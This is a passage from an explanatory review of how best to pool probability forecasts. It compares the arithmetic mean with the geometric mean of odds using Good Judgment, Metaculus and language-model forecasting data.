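| Each report holds in one of two equally likely cases, and only one case applies | Arithmetic mean of probabilities |
| Both reports repeat the same evidence | Geometric mean of odds |
| The reports use independent evidence, and each doubles the log odds that its evidence justifies | Geometric mean of odds |
| The reports use independent evidence and are calibrated, from a starting point of 50% | Product of the odds |

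The second row gives the geometric mean little support, because two calibrated reports of the same evidence from the same starting point are identical, and every average returns them unchanged. In the third row, the geometric mean is exact because the forecasters' overstatement cancels the effect of taking a root. Suppose the evidence of two forecasters justifies odds of 4 to 1 and 2 to 1 separately, and 8 to 1, or 88.9%, together, but they report 16 to 1 and 4 to 1. The geometric mean takes the square root of the product, 64, and gives the correct odds of 8 to 1, whereas the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 87.1%. With ten forecasters, the geometric mean takes a tenth root, so each would have to overstate the log odds tenfold. These conditions are much narrower than those under which the arithmetic mean is exact.

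An inexact rule can still be useful, and the two averages were never far apart in the simulations. Where the arithmetic mean was correct, using the geometric mean of odds worsened the log score by only about 0.001 per question. Where the geometric mean was correct because both forecasters exaggerated, using the arithmetic mean worsened it by about 0.010. Neither average was correct for calibrated reports of independent evidence, where the arithmetic mean worsened the score by about 0.06 and the geometric mean by about 0.05.

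Real forecasters usually share some of their evidence and have some of their own. Tammet and colleagues also tested this case, giving two forecasters one shared observation and one private observation each. They then searched for the best single factor to multiply both forecasters' log odds by before adding them. A factor of 0.5 gives the geometric mean of odds, and a factor of 1 gives the product of the odds. The best factor was 0.6, but it still did about 0.03 worse on the log score than the correct probability, because the right correction depends on what each forecaster observed on each question. They assume throughout that the process generating the reports is known, and leave open how to infer it from data.

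## What did the Good Judgment data show?

The right rule depends on how the forecasts came about, which nobody knows exactly for a real crowd. Researchers have therefore tested the rules on questions with known answers. Much of this work uses data from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the US intelligence community.

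### The tournament and its forecasters

Five teams competed over four seasons, and the Good Judgment Project won. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat an official control group by 60% in the first year and by 78% in the second. It also beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%.

The project's thousands of forecasters answered questions about world politics, economics and security, which stayed open for weeks or months. On 1 September 2011, for example, the project asked whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months (it did not). *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 498 closed questions over the four seasons and uses only the 368 yes/no questions in its analysis.

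The project also ran experiments in which it randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning. Team members could debate a question, but each gave a separate forecast. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year. The data therefore contain several groups of very different skill, and the difference in performance between the two averages varies among them.

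Forecasters could revise their forecasts whenever they liked, but most did so rarely. On one question that was open from July to December 2012, 522 forecasters made 1,669 forecasts, or about three each in five months. A pooled forecast on any given day therefore combines recent forecasts with old ones. Most pooling rules use one forecast from each person, regardless of its age. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) presents a statistical model for forecasts that experts update seldom and at irregular times.

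### Sixty-nine questions

The best-known comparison of pooling rules on geopolitical forecasts is *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014). It used probabilities that more than 1,300 forecasters had given for 69 events. It compared rules including the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the median, the geometric mean of odds, an extremised version of the geometric mean, and the beta-transformed linear pool. The beta-transformed linear pool takes the arithmetic mean and then passes it through a curve that can push it away from 50%.

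Their own rule was the extremised one, with a factor $a$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a \cdot \frac{\ln o_1 + \ln o_2 + \dots + \ln o_n}{n}.$$

With $a = 1$, this is the plain geometric mean of odds. With $a = 2$, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%, and 10% becomes 1.2%.

The formula comes from a simple model in which each forecaster's log odds are the correct log odds divided by $a$, plus a random error that follows a bell curve. Averaging the log odds cancels much of the error, and multiplying by $a$ undoes the division. If $a$ is above 1, the model's forecasters are all underconfident to the same degree. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the real forecasts did not have the distribution that the model assumes, but the formula still did well on them.

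The extremised geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score of all the rules, followed by some of the more complex methods and then the plain geometric mean of odds. The plain version beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and Sevilla, who summarised the results, called its lead robust. The team's simulations gave similar results. At the time, this study was the only direct evidence from real forecasts that Sevilla cited for the recommendation.

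The extremised rule had an advantage because Satopää and colleagues fitted its factor $a$ to the data. A factor chosen with knowledge of the outcomes will usually perform better on those questions than on new ones. They argue that a rule with only one adjustable number is robust against this kind of overfitting, and one number is hard to overfit badly. Sevilla was still wary and did not recommend extremising outright. The comparison between the two plain averages avoids this problem because neither has a parameter to fit.

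Every rule was scored on only 69 questions, which limits how much the results can show. Having 1,300 forecasters makes each pooled forecast steadier but doesn't add outcomes to score it against. When an event is unlikely, the geometric mean of odds usually gains a little if it doesn't happen and loses much more if it does, so a few more or fewer surprises could change the size of its lead considerably.

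### How much of the gain comes from averaging log odds?

The extremised geometric mean can beat the arithmetic mean for two reasons. Averaging log odds may be better than averaging probabilities, or the crowd's forecasts may have needed a correction, which might have helped the arithmetic mean just as much. Turner and colleagues published a test in 2014 that separates the two explanations.

Their forecasts came from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, not Good Judgment. It was another IARPA-funded forecasting project, and it recruited its own volunteers through a website. In all, 1,401 people forecast 176 yes/no questions about whether something would happen by a certain date, such as whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011.

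To correct a forecast $p$, Turner and colleagues replaced it with a recalibrated forecast $c$, using a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \gamma \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\delta.$$

A $\gamma$ above 1 extremises, just as $a$ does. The other number, $\delta$, multiplies the odds, so a $\delta$ below 1 lowers every forecast. For all the scores below, they split the questions into tenths and scored each tenth with the $\gamma$ and $\delta$ estimated from the other nine, so no question was used to estimate the values it was scored with.

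| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | about 0.153 | – |
| Take the arithmetic mean, then recalibrate it | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Recalibrate each person separately, then average probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
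| Recalibrate each person separately, then average log odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, because both averages could be stretched and shifted in the same way. The second row is a recalibrated arithmetic mean of probabilities. The fourth is a recalibrated geometric mean of odds, because on the log-odds scale a correction that is the same for everyone can come before or after the averaging. The average of $\gamma \ln o_i + \ln \delta$ is $\gamma$ times the average log odds, plus $\ln \delta$. The geometric mean still scored better, with 0.112 against 0.120.

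Most of the gain, however, came from recalibration. Recalibrating the arithmetic mean lowered the Brier score from 0.153 to 0.120, and switching to log odds lowered it by another 0.008, about a fifth of the total improvement. The benefit of switching is also quite uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the recalibrated arithmetic mean's improvement runs from 8.8% to 35.4%, which includes the recalibrated geometric mean's 26.7%.

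The fitted correction is also not quite what one would expect from the literature on extremising. For the log-odds average, $\gamma$ was 1.16 and $\delta$ was 0.50. The first number stretches the forecasts only slightly, and the second cuts the odds in half:

| Geometric mean of odds, as a probability | After stretching only | After stretching and halving the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 9% |
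| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 83% | 71% |

This crowd's main error was overestimating the chance that events would happen, and the correction lowers even a forecast of 80%. Turner and colleagues point out that most of the events did not occur. They had also restricted their questions to the form "will X happen by date Y?", where "no" usually means that nothing changes. Halving the odds on a set of questions with more "yes" answers could make the forecasts much worse.

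This also affects the finding that recalibrating and then averaging log odds gave a better Brier score than the simple average on 86% of individual questions. When most events don't happen, a method that lowers most forecasts will score better on most questions almost automatically. The 26.7% improvement in the average score is a better guide, since it also reflects how much worse the method did on the remaining questions.

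Fitting a separate correction for each forecaster, rather than a single one for everybody, added little. With log odds, it improved the average score from 0.112 to 0.110, but the single correction did better on 131 of the 176 questions. With probabilities, separate corrections did clearly worse. Turner and colleagues concluded that the added complexity wasn't worth it. They found the same pattern with the log score.

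All five of the study's methods recalibrate the forecasts in some way, so it has no score for the plain geometric mean of odds. Its support for averaging log odds applies to people who have past questions to estimate a correction from, not to someone pooling a few estimates for a single event, who has no such questions.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used the Good Judgment forecasts to find out why some rules score better than others. They included all four years of data but kept only yes/no questions open for at most 180 days. They reworded questions where necessary so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

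Their model divides a forecaster's errors into bias, noise and missing information. Bias is a systematic tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as the effect of an irrelevant news story. Missing information is anything relevant to the event that the forecaster doesn't know. A pooling rule can improve on individual forecasts by reducing bias, cancelling noise or combining what different people know. Fitting the model to forecasts and outcomes gives an estimate of how much each of these contributes to a rule's improvement in Brier score.

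Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested a close relative of the log-odds average, the probit average, but not the log-odds average itself. The probit of a probability is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% has a probit of 0 and 10% has one of −1.28. Like log odds, probits have no upper or lower limit, but they spread out extreme probabilities less. For the three hurricane forecasts of 10%, 25% and 70%, the probit average is 31.7%, closer to the geometric mean of odds (30.7%) than to the arithmetic mean (35%). For forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, the probit average is 1.4%, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%, and the arithmetic mean is 5.05%. Results for the probit average should therefore carry over fairly well to the geometric mean of odds, except where someone gives a very extreme forecast. This study had none, because the researchers changed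 every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%.

The first analysis covered forecasts that untrained people made alone, 30 days before each question resolved. Averaging their probabilities cancelled noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 compared with a typical individual's. But averaging also added bias and lost some information, which together worsened the score by about 0.02, for a net improvement of about 0.05. The added bias is the pull towards 50% that Baron, Mellers and colleagues had described. Increasing the crowd from 5 forecasters to 75 cancelled a little more noise but did not change this pull.

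The probit average removed nearly all of this added bias and kept the information that the arithmetic mean lost. Almost all of its improvement over individual forecasters came from cancelling noise. Trimming (discarding some of the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging) could also remove most of the bias from the arithmetic mean. But nobody can know beforehand how much to trim, so Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues recommend the probit average over the arithmetic mean, the trimmed mean and the median.

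The researchers formed crowds of ten by mixing members of one team with people who had worked alone. The more of the ten had worked alone, the better the probit average did relative to the arithmetic mean, the trimmed mean and the median. People who don't talk to each other tend to disagree more, and disagreement pulls the arithmetic mean towards 50%. If five people separately arrive at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, their arithmetic mean is 19% and their geometric mean of odds is 12%. If they then talk it over and move to 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 20%, the averages are 11% and 10%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

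Among superforecasters, the differences between the rules were small and not statistically significant, and trimming made no noticeable difference. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues suggest that these forecasters may have been close to the limit of what anyone could know about the questions. If so, their remaining disagreements were mostly noise, which any sensible average would cancel. The Good Judgment data therefore favour a log-odds type of average mainly for ordinary forecasters working on their own, and give no clear reason to prefer it for a panel of highly skilled people who share what they know.

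None of the averages, on either scale, was the best method for the untrained forecasters. Their individual forecasts were too close to 50%, and the probit average left that bias roughly unchanged. A Bayesian method that usually pushes the probit average further from 50% did better. In the second year, the project also ran prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcomes, and these gave the largest improvement of any method that doesn't need a record of past forecasts.

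Recalibration helped here as well. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues recalibrated the probit average by stretching and shifting it, using amounts estimated from all the other questions. They also tried dropping older forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with good records and to those who updated often. When they combined all these adjustments, essentially all of the reduction in bias came from recalibration, and recalibration alone did about as well as any combination. It sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before a question resolved, probably because it was fitted partly to chance patterns in the past data. For superforecasters, simple averaging did as well as these trained methods except shortly before a question resolved.

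These effect sizes come from a fitted model, and another model might divide the errors differently. But Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in another crowd. Averaging on an unbounded scale helped somewhat in both cases, and a correction learned from past questions helped more.

### Other experts and an early null result

Hanea and colleagues (2021) compared many pooling rules on three other sets of expert forecasts, collected with structured protocols for eliciting judgements. They judged the pooled forecasts by accuracy, calibration and informativeness, and found that most of the rules performed very similarly. A pooler can weight experts by their scores on similar earlier questions. Much of the work was about finding other signs of who is likely to be right, for use when there are no such scores.

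Karvetski and colleagues have since looked for such a sign in the Good Judgment forecasters' written explanations. They had language models score more than 55,000 explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as the use of past frequencies or a tendency to oversimplify. The combined score predicted a forecaster's accuracy over a season with a correlation of 0.51, and they found that using it to weight forecasts could improve the pooled forecast. These weights can be used with either average.

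In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions with probabilities, and the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well. As Sevilla explains, this is probably because the individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%. Within that range, the averages can't differ by more than about 12 percentage points, and for most groups the gap is far smaller.

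If a group's members give 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the arithmetic mean is 75% and the geometric mean of odds is 77%. If 77% is the true probability, forecasting 75% instead worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the difference, $0.02^2$, or 0.0004 per question. Chance has a much larger effect. Over 100 such questions, the difference between the two rules' average scores would vary by about 0.0017 from one set of questions to another because of random variation in the outcomes. An experiment of this size could not have detected the geometric mean's advantage even if it had been present on every question.

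Seaver's result is therefore no evidence that the averages perform equally well when forecasts are extreme.

### Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can forecast, takes its name from the project. It was still taking suggestions for new questions in 2026 (*What forecasting questions should we ask?*, 2026). Its users try to beat a crowd median rather than either of the two averages. The site calculates a Brier score for each day a user has an active forecast, and carries each forecast forward until the user changes it.

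Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds on this site's questions. The closest study is Kotamraju and Blanco's *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021). They collected 441 yes/no questions from the site, with 96,664 forecasts, and tried to predict the answer to each question on every day it was open.

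One of their simple methods was a majority vote, which counts how many people think "yes" is more likely. Another was a weighted vote, which adds up the probabilities for "yes" and for "no" and picks the larger total. This is equivalent to checking whether the arithmetic mean is above 50%. With forecasts of 99%, 45% and 45%, the majority vote gives "no", but the weighted vote gives "yes" because the mean is 63%. The geometric mean of odds is 80%, so it would also give "yes".

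| Method | Days called correctly, using only that day's forecasts | Days called correctly, using each person's latest forecast from the past ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.9% | 77.3% |
| Weighted vote | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| Neural network, forecasts only | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Neural network, forecasts, question and written reasons | 80.0% | 81.3% |

The table suggests that the text people write alongside their numbers contains useful information, and that it helps to include forecasts from the last few days. We can't tell from it which average is better, because the geometric mean is not among the methods. The measure also counts only whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50%, and the two averages usually fall on the same side.

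The tournament results can't simply fill this gap, because users of the public site can see the crowd's forecast, and some mention it. Kotamraju and Blanco quote one forecaster who gave 100% and noted that the crowd was already at 98%. If people move towards the crowd's figure, their forecasts will be closer together than those of people working alone, and the two averages will differ less. But a public site also attracts people who enter 0% or 100% without much thought, and a single such entry can determine the geometric mean of odds unless the pooler limits extreme forecasts. The forecasts that Kotamraju and Blanco collected would be enough for a first answer about which effect is larger, if someone pooled each day's numbers by both rules and scored the pooled probabilities themselves.

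## What did the Metaculus data show?

There is a direct comparison of the two averages for Metaculus, another public forecasting site. Thousands of people use it to forecast events in science, technology and politics. They enter a probability for each question and can change it until the question closes. Unlike in a prediction market, users don't buy or sell anything, so there is no market price to use as the combined forecast, and the site needs a rule for pooling their probabilities.

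### The 2021 test

When Sevilla first recommended the geometric mean of odds in 2021, a reader who posts as Simon M replied with a test on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. That is about twelve times as many as the 69 in the Good Judgment study. The median question had 78 forecasters. A tenth of the questions had 34 or fewer, and another tenth had 188 or more.

Simon M worked from histograms rather than individual forecasts. For each question, Metaculus supplied the share of the crowd at every whole percentage from 1% to 99%. The log odds therefore ran only from −4.60 to +4.60, which limited how far one extreme forecast could move the geometric mean of odds. On a question with 78 equally weighted forecasters, someone who moves from 50% to 1% lowers the average log odds by 0.06, enough to take a pooled forecast from 10% to 9.5%. A single forecast of one in a billion would lower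 the average much more, but the histograms could not record one. Because they stop at 1% and 99%, they are also a poor guide to rare events.

The test used the last histogram recorded for each question, so it measured the accuracy of the crowd's final forecast. Timing makes a large difference to the scores. For questions that resolved by mid-March 2023, Metaculus' track-record page gave the crowd a Brier score of 0.126 over the whole time the questions were open, but 0.092 at resolution. Simon M's figures don't show how the two averages compare in the early weeks of a question, when people know less and may disagree more.

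Lower scores are better in both halves of the table:

| Pooling rule | Brier, recency-weighted | Log, recency-weighted | Brier, unweighted | Log, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |

The geometric mean of odds came first in every column. It beat the arithmetic mean on both the Brier score (by 5% or 6%) and the log score (by 6% or 7%), as Neyman had expected.

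### Recency weighting mattered more

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than changing the average did. Recency weighting lowered the arithmetic mean's Brier score by 0.016, while switching to the geometric mean of odds without weighting lowered it by 0.008. The arithmetic mean with recency weights (0.122) therefore scored better than the geometric mean of odds without them (0.130). Weighting improved the log score by 0.039 to 0.046 and changing the average improved it by 0.022 to 0.029, so weighting still helped more, but by less than a factor of two.

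Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from the oldest, 1, to the newest, $N$. Forecast number $n$ then gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{\sqrt{n}}.$$

According to Metaculus, this means that roughly $\sqrt{N}$ people have to enter or revise a forecast to change the pooled figure substantially. With 78 forecasters, $\sqrt{N}$ is about nine. The newest nine forecasts have 45% of the total weight, and the oldest 39 have 5%.

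If everyone's errors were independent and equally large, this weighted average of the 78 forecasts would be only about as steady as a plain average of 30. The weights still helped, which suggests that many of the older forecasts were badly out of date.

Suppose 60 people forecast 40% early on. News then arrives that makes the event very likely, and 18 more people join and forecast 95%. None of the first 60 comes back to update their forecast.

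| | Unweighted | Recency-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 53% | 79% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 59% | 88% |
| Median | 40% | 95% |

Weighting the forecasts moves each mean by more than 25 percentage points, while switching between the means moves the result by six to nine points. If the news is as strong as the newcomers think, the unweighted pools are all much too low. The geometric mean of odds is a little less wrong because the 95% forecasts are further from zero in log-odds than the 40% forecasts are. Some of its lead in the unweighted columns could therefore come from giving more influence to people who had seen decisive news.

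The weights depend only on the order of the forecasts. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, points out that their effect can be very different when there are many forecasters or frequent updates. If 78 people forecast on the first afternoon and nobody forecasts again for a year, the last of them still counts far more than the first, although neither forecast reflects anything that happened during the year.

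### Weighting by track record

Simon M also concluded that weighting people by the quality of their past forecasts works even better than weighting by recency. The evidence was the Metaculus Prediction, a pooled forecast that the site computed with a proprietary method. Its Brier score of 0.110 and log score of 0.359 were better than those of every simple average.

This conclusion is much less secure than the one about recency. The Metaculus Prediction was available for only 722 of the 847 questions, so it was not scored on the same set of questions as the other rules. It also both weighted the forecasters and adjusted the forecasts' calibration, and the scores don't separate the two effects. Its lead did not last, either. Simon M later added that the Metaculus Prediction had been underperforming on newer questions, and for questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score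 of 0.107 for it and 0.108 for the ordinary crowd forecast.

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* tried a simpler use of track records. For each of up to 1,033 yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters, it ranked the forecasters by how well they had done before the question opened and pooled only the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, using the site's recency-weighted median. These small groups never clearly beat the full crowd. The best 5 did worse on average than everyone else combined, and the best 20 or more beat everyone else only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters.

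Removing the lowest-ranked forecasters also made the crowd slightly worse, perhaps because most of them were new to the site. The Metaculus Prediction still beat the full crowd in most of these comparisons. Past performance is therefore somewhat informative, but giving good forecasters extra weight seems safer than ignoring the others. The employee thought the geometric mean of odds was probably better than the mean or the median for pooling yes/no forecasts, but didn't test it, and warned that another pooling rule could change all the results.

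### The 330 most recent questions

A later run of the test covered 856 questions, with separate results for the 330 most recent. It used recency weights throughout and added two rules. Both rules fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve from 0% to 100%, to each question's forecasts. The pooled forecast is the curve's mean under one rule and its median under the other.

| Pooling rule | Brier, all 856 | Log, all 856 | Brier, latest 330 | Log, latest 330 |
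|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.090 | 0.290 |
| Median of the beta curve | 0.118 | 0.378 | 0.091 | 0.297 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.091 | 0.294 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.391 | 0.094 | 0.310 |
| Mean of the beta curve | 0.123 | 0.396 | 0.095 | 0.314 |

The geometric mean of odds still did better on the 330 recent questions, but its lead on the Brier score was 0.004, compared with 0.006 on all 856. Since the 856 include the 330, its lead on the older 526 must have been about 0.007. On the log score, the lead fell only from 0.021 to 0.020. Because all the scores were better on the recent questions, that lead was larger in percentage terms, at 6.5% compared with 5.4%.

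Simon M reported that, by Metaculus' own measure, the crowd's forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. Underconfidence favours the average further from 50%, which is usually the geometric mean of odds, so one would expect the gap in performance to shrink as the crowd became better calibrated.

The median improved most. It had scored almost the same as the arithmetic mean on the Brier score, but on the recent questions it scored almost the same as the geometric mean of odds. Simon M plotted rolling averages of the scores for the median and the geometric mean, and the two were close to indistinguishable over the last 200 or so questions. Fitting a beta curve brought no clear benefit, and the curve's mean did slightly worse than the plain arithmetic mean in every column.

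### How solid is the difference?

Neither run came with error bars, but the uncertainty can be roughly estimated. If the two averages typically differed by five percentage points, the difference between their Brier scores on a single question would have a standard deviation of about 0.035. Over 847 independent questions, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.0012, and the observed gap of 0.006 would be five times as large. For the 330 recent questions, the standard error would be about 0.0019, and the gap of 0.004 would be 2.1 times as large. On those assumptions, chance is unlikely to explain the first result, and it is a somewhat more plausible explanation for the second.

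But the questions were not independent. A site like Metaculus often has several questions open about the same election, epidemic or company, and one surprise can settle them all in the same direction. If the 847 questions carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, the standard error would double to about 0.0025, and the gap would be 2.4 standard errors instead of five. The four columns of the 2021 table are not four separate confirmations either, because they all use the same forecasts and outcomes.

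The forecasters weren't independent, either. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest entries don't influence everyone else, but after that forecasters can see it. Seeing the crowd's forecast may have narrowed the gap between the averages, as it may have on Good Judgment Open.

The figures aren't broken down by how much the forecasters disagreed, which would be the most useful addition. When Simon M published them, a reader suggested repeating the test on questions where the forecasts varied widely, since the choice of average matters most there. When nearly everyone says 70%, every rule returns about 70%, so including such questions shrinks the average difference between the rules. Most of the gap may come from a minority of questions like the following one.

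Suppose 60 forecasters give an event 2% and 20 others give it 50%. The arithmetic mean is 14% and the geometric mean of odds is 5.1%. The geometric mean's Brier score is better by 0.017 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.16 if it does. Over many such questions, the geometric mean scores better on average as long as fewer than about one in ten of the events happen. We can't tell from an average over all 847 questions whether it won because the confident majority was usually right in these cases or because of many small gains on ordinary questions, which someone deciding how to pool a divided panel's forecasts would need to know.

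The data for such a breakdown exist. According to a comment under *Some research ideas in forecasting*, Metaculus held a competition with cash prizes and, as part of it, opened its full database of a million individual forecasts to researchers who applied. Before that, only the questions and their resolutions had been available in full. The R package MetaculR calculates the crowd's average log odds as well as its mean and median.

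### Why an inconsistent rule came first

In the 2021 test, the best score among the simple averages came from a third method, the geometric mean of probabilities without the rescaling that makes "yes" and "no" sum to 100%. With recency weights, it had a Brier score of 0.114 and a log score of 0.368, compared with 0.116 and 0.370 for the geometric mean of odds (lower is better). Without weights, its Brier score was 0.128, compared with 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, and the two tied at 0.409 on the log score.

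Simon M included the unscaled geometric mean on purpose. Many Metaculus questions are about whether some interesting event will happen, and users tended to overestimate how often the answer would be "yes". Whenever forecasters disagree, the unscaled geometric mean is lower than the geometric mean of odds, so using it corrects part of that error.

For example, forecasts of 1% and 30% have an unscaled geometric mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds of 6.2%. If the question is reworded to ask whether the event will *not* happen, the forecasts become 99% and 70%, and their unscaled geometric mean is 83.2%. That leaves 16.8% for the event, which is higher than the arithmetic mean of 15.5%. The other rules in the test give the same answer however the question is worded.

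To check this explanation, Sevilla took the last 860 or so resolved questions, turned each forecast into the probability of "no", took the unscaled geometric mean and converted the result back. The rule now pushed the forecasts up instead of down, and its scores became significantly worse. Its original win had therefore depended on which outcome people had worded as "yes".

Even for a crowd with this bias, the unscaled geometric mean is a strange way to correct it, because the size of the correction depends on how much the forecasters disagree, not on how biased they are. If every forecaster says 30% and the event has a 20% chance, the unscaled geometric mean is still 30%. Estimating the bias from past questions and lowering the odds by that amount, as Turner and colleagues did with another crowd, would also correct unanimous forecasts.

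Sevilla at first suggested the unscaled mean as a possible fix for crowds that overestimate "yes". In a later rerun on Metaculus questions, it no longer beat the geometric mean of odds, and Sevilla withdrew the suggestion. Overestimating "yes" also gives the geometric mean of odds an advantage over the arithmetic mean on questions where most forecasts are below 50%, because the geometric mean is usually lower on those questions.

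### What Metaculus publishes now

In November 2026, Metaculus still used the recency-weighted median, not the geometric mean of odds, for the Community Prediction, its headline figure for a yes/no question. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, from 2026, calls it a "robust time-weighted aggregation". On the 330 recent questions, the geometric mean of odds beat the median by only 0.001 on the Brier score and 0.004 on the log score, so the site loses little accuracy by these measures. The median is also easier to explain and harder for a few careless users to distort.

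Unlike the arithmetic mean, the median can give probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes that don't sum to 100%. Metaculus warns that this can happen in question groups, where each outcome has its own question. In the earlier example of three experts who each favour a different one of three outcomes, the medians are 25% each and sum to only 75%, whereas the geometric means of odds sum to 97.4%. Metaculus has a separate format for single questions with several mutually exclusive answers, in which the probabilities do sum to 100%.

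Metaculus has also changed how it handles old forecasts since Simon M's analysis. By default, it now withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms or changes it. On a 500-day question, that means after 50 days. This removes many of the stale forecasts that recency weighting had to suppress in 2021, so the weighting may make less difference today. Metaculus also permits a wider range of forecasts than the old histograms did, from 0.1% to 99.9%, which gives extreme forecasts more influence on the geometric mean of odds.

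Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and users can now see it only in the Aggregation Explorer tool. A third-party guide on skills.sh lists four pooling options in Metaculus' API: recency-weighted (the default), unweighted, the Metaculus Prediction, and "single aggregation". None of these names mentions the geometric mean of odds.

Apart from Sevilla's short rerun, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the comparison on human forecasts from Metaculus between 2022 and 2026. The site's own research has moved towards bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects eleven Metaculus analyses from October 2024 to May 2026, and its advice on pooling is for people who build bots.

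Simon M tried to set up a test on future questions by opening a Metaculus question series about the size of the effect. One Metaculus question that matches the series is *Will mean log-odds outperform mean probability for the next 100 questions?* Only 13 people forecast on it, and their Community Prediction was 64%. As of December 2024, it had closed but had not been resolved.

Those 13 forecasters were more doubtful than the earlier results suggest. If the geometric mean of odds had a true advantage of 0.004 on the Brier score, and the two averages typically differed by five percentage points, it would score better in about nine out of ten sets of 100 independent questions. Their forecast of 64% makes sense if they expected the advantage to keep shrinking, or if they thought that many of the next 100 questions would depend on the same events.

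## Which average works better for forecasts by language models?

Forecasts by language models allow a cleaner test of the two averages than forecasts from a public website. A researcher can put the same question to dozens of models on the same day with the same instructions, so no forecast is out of date and no model has access to the others' answers. They can also run one model several times to measure how much its forecasts vary.

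The main difficulty is that a model's training data may include the answer. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared eleven models on questions that resolved before and after their training data ended. Their forecasts fell on the right side of 50% between 5 and 26 percentage points more often on the earlier questions. A fair test therefore needs questions that resolve after the training data ends.

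### An early comparison on ForecastBench

Much of this research uses ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed to avoid this problem. It originally released 1,000 questions every two weeks, none with a known answer when the forecasts were due. Some questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others came from datasets. One dataset question, for example, was whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher on a later date.

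Karger and colleagues gave each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) three prompts written by superforecasters, then combined the nine resulting forecasts for each question. The geometric mean of probabilities had a Brier score of 0.194, as did a rule they call the "geometric mean of log odds". They presumably meant the geometric mean of odds, because log odds are negative for probabilities below 50% and negative numbers have no useful geometric mean. The median and a trimmed mean both scored 0.197.

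Two standard errors on each score were about 0.024, eight times the difference between the rules. This somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty about the difference, because all the rules pooled the same forecasts of the same events, but Karger and colleagues didn't report a standard error for the difference. They also didn't test the ordinary, untrimmed arithmetic mean.

The questions in this comparison seem to have come from an older collection, not from ForecastBench. They resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, before the newest models' training data ended. On the same collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 0.178 with a different prompt, better than any of the pooled forecasts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for either average.

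### Fifteen models without search

Douven asked fifteen models yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold. Ten were large models that companies run in the cloud, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and five were small enough to run on a local computer. Douven prompted each model to think briefly, not to search the internet, and to finish with a probability. Ninety-four of the questions resolved after every model's training data ended, and 44 of those resolved "yes".

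| Brier score on the 94 questions (lower is better) | Ten cloud models | Five small local models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.312 | 0.340 |
| Median | 0.343 | 0.354 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.360 | 0.378 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.378 | 0.368 |

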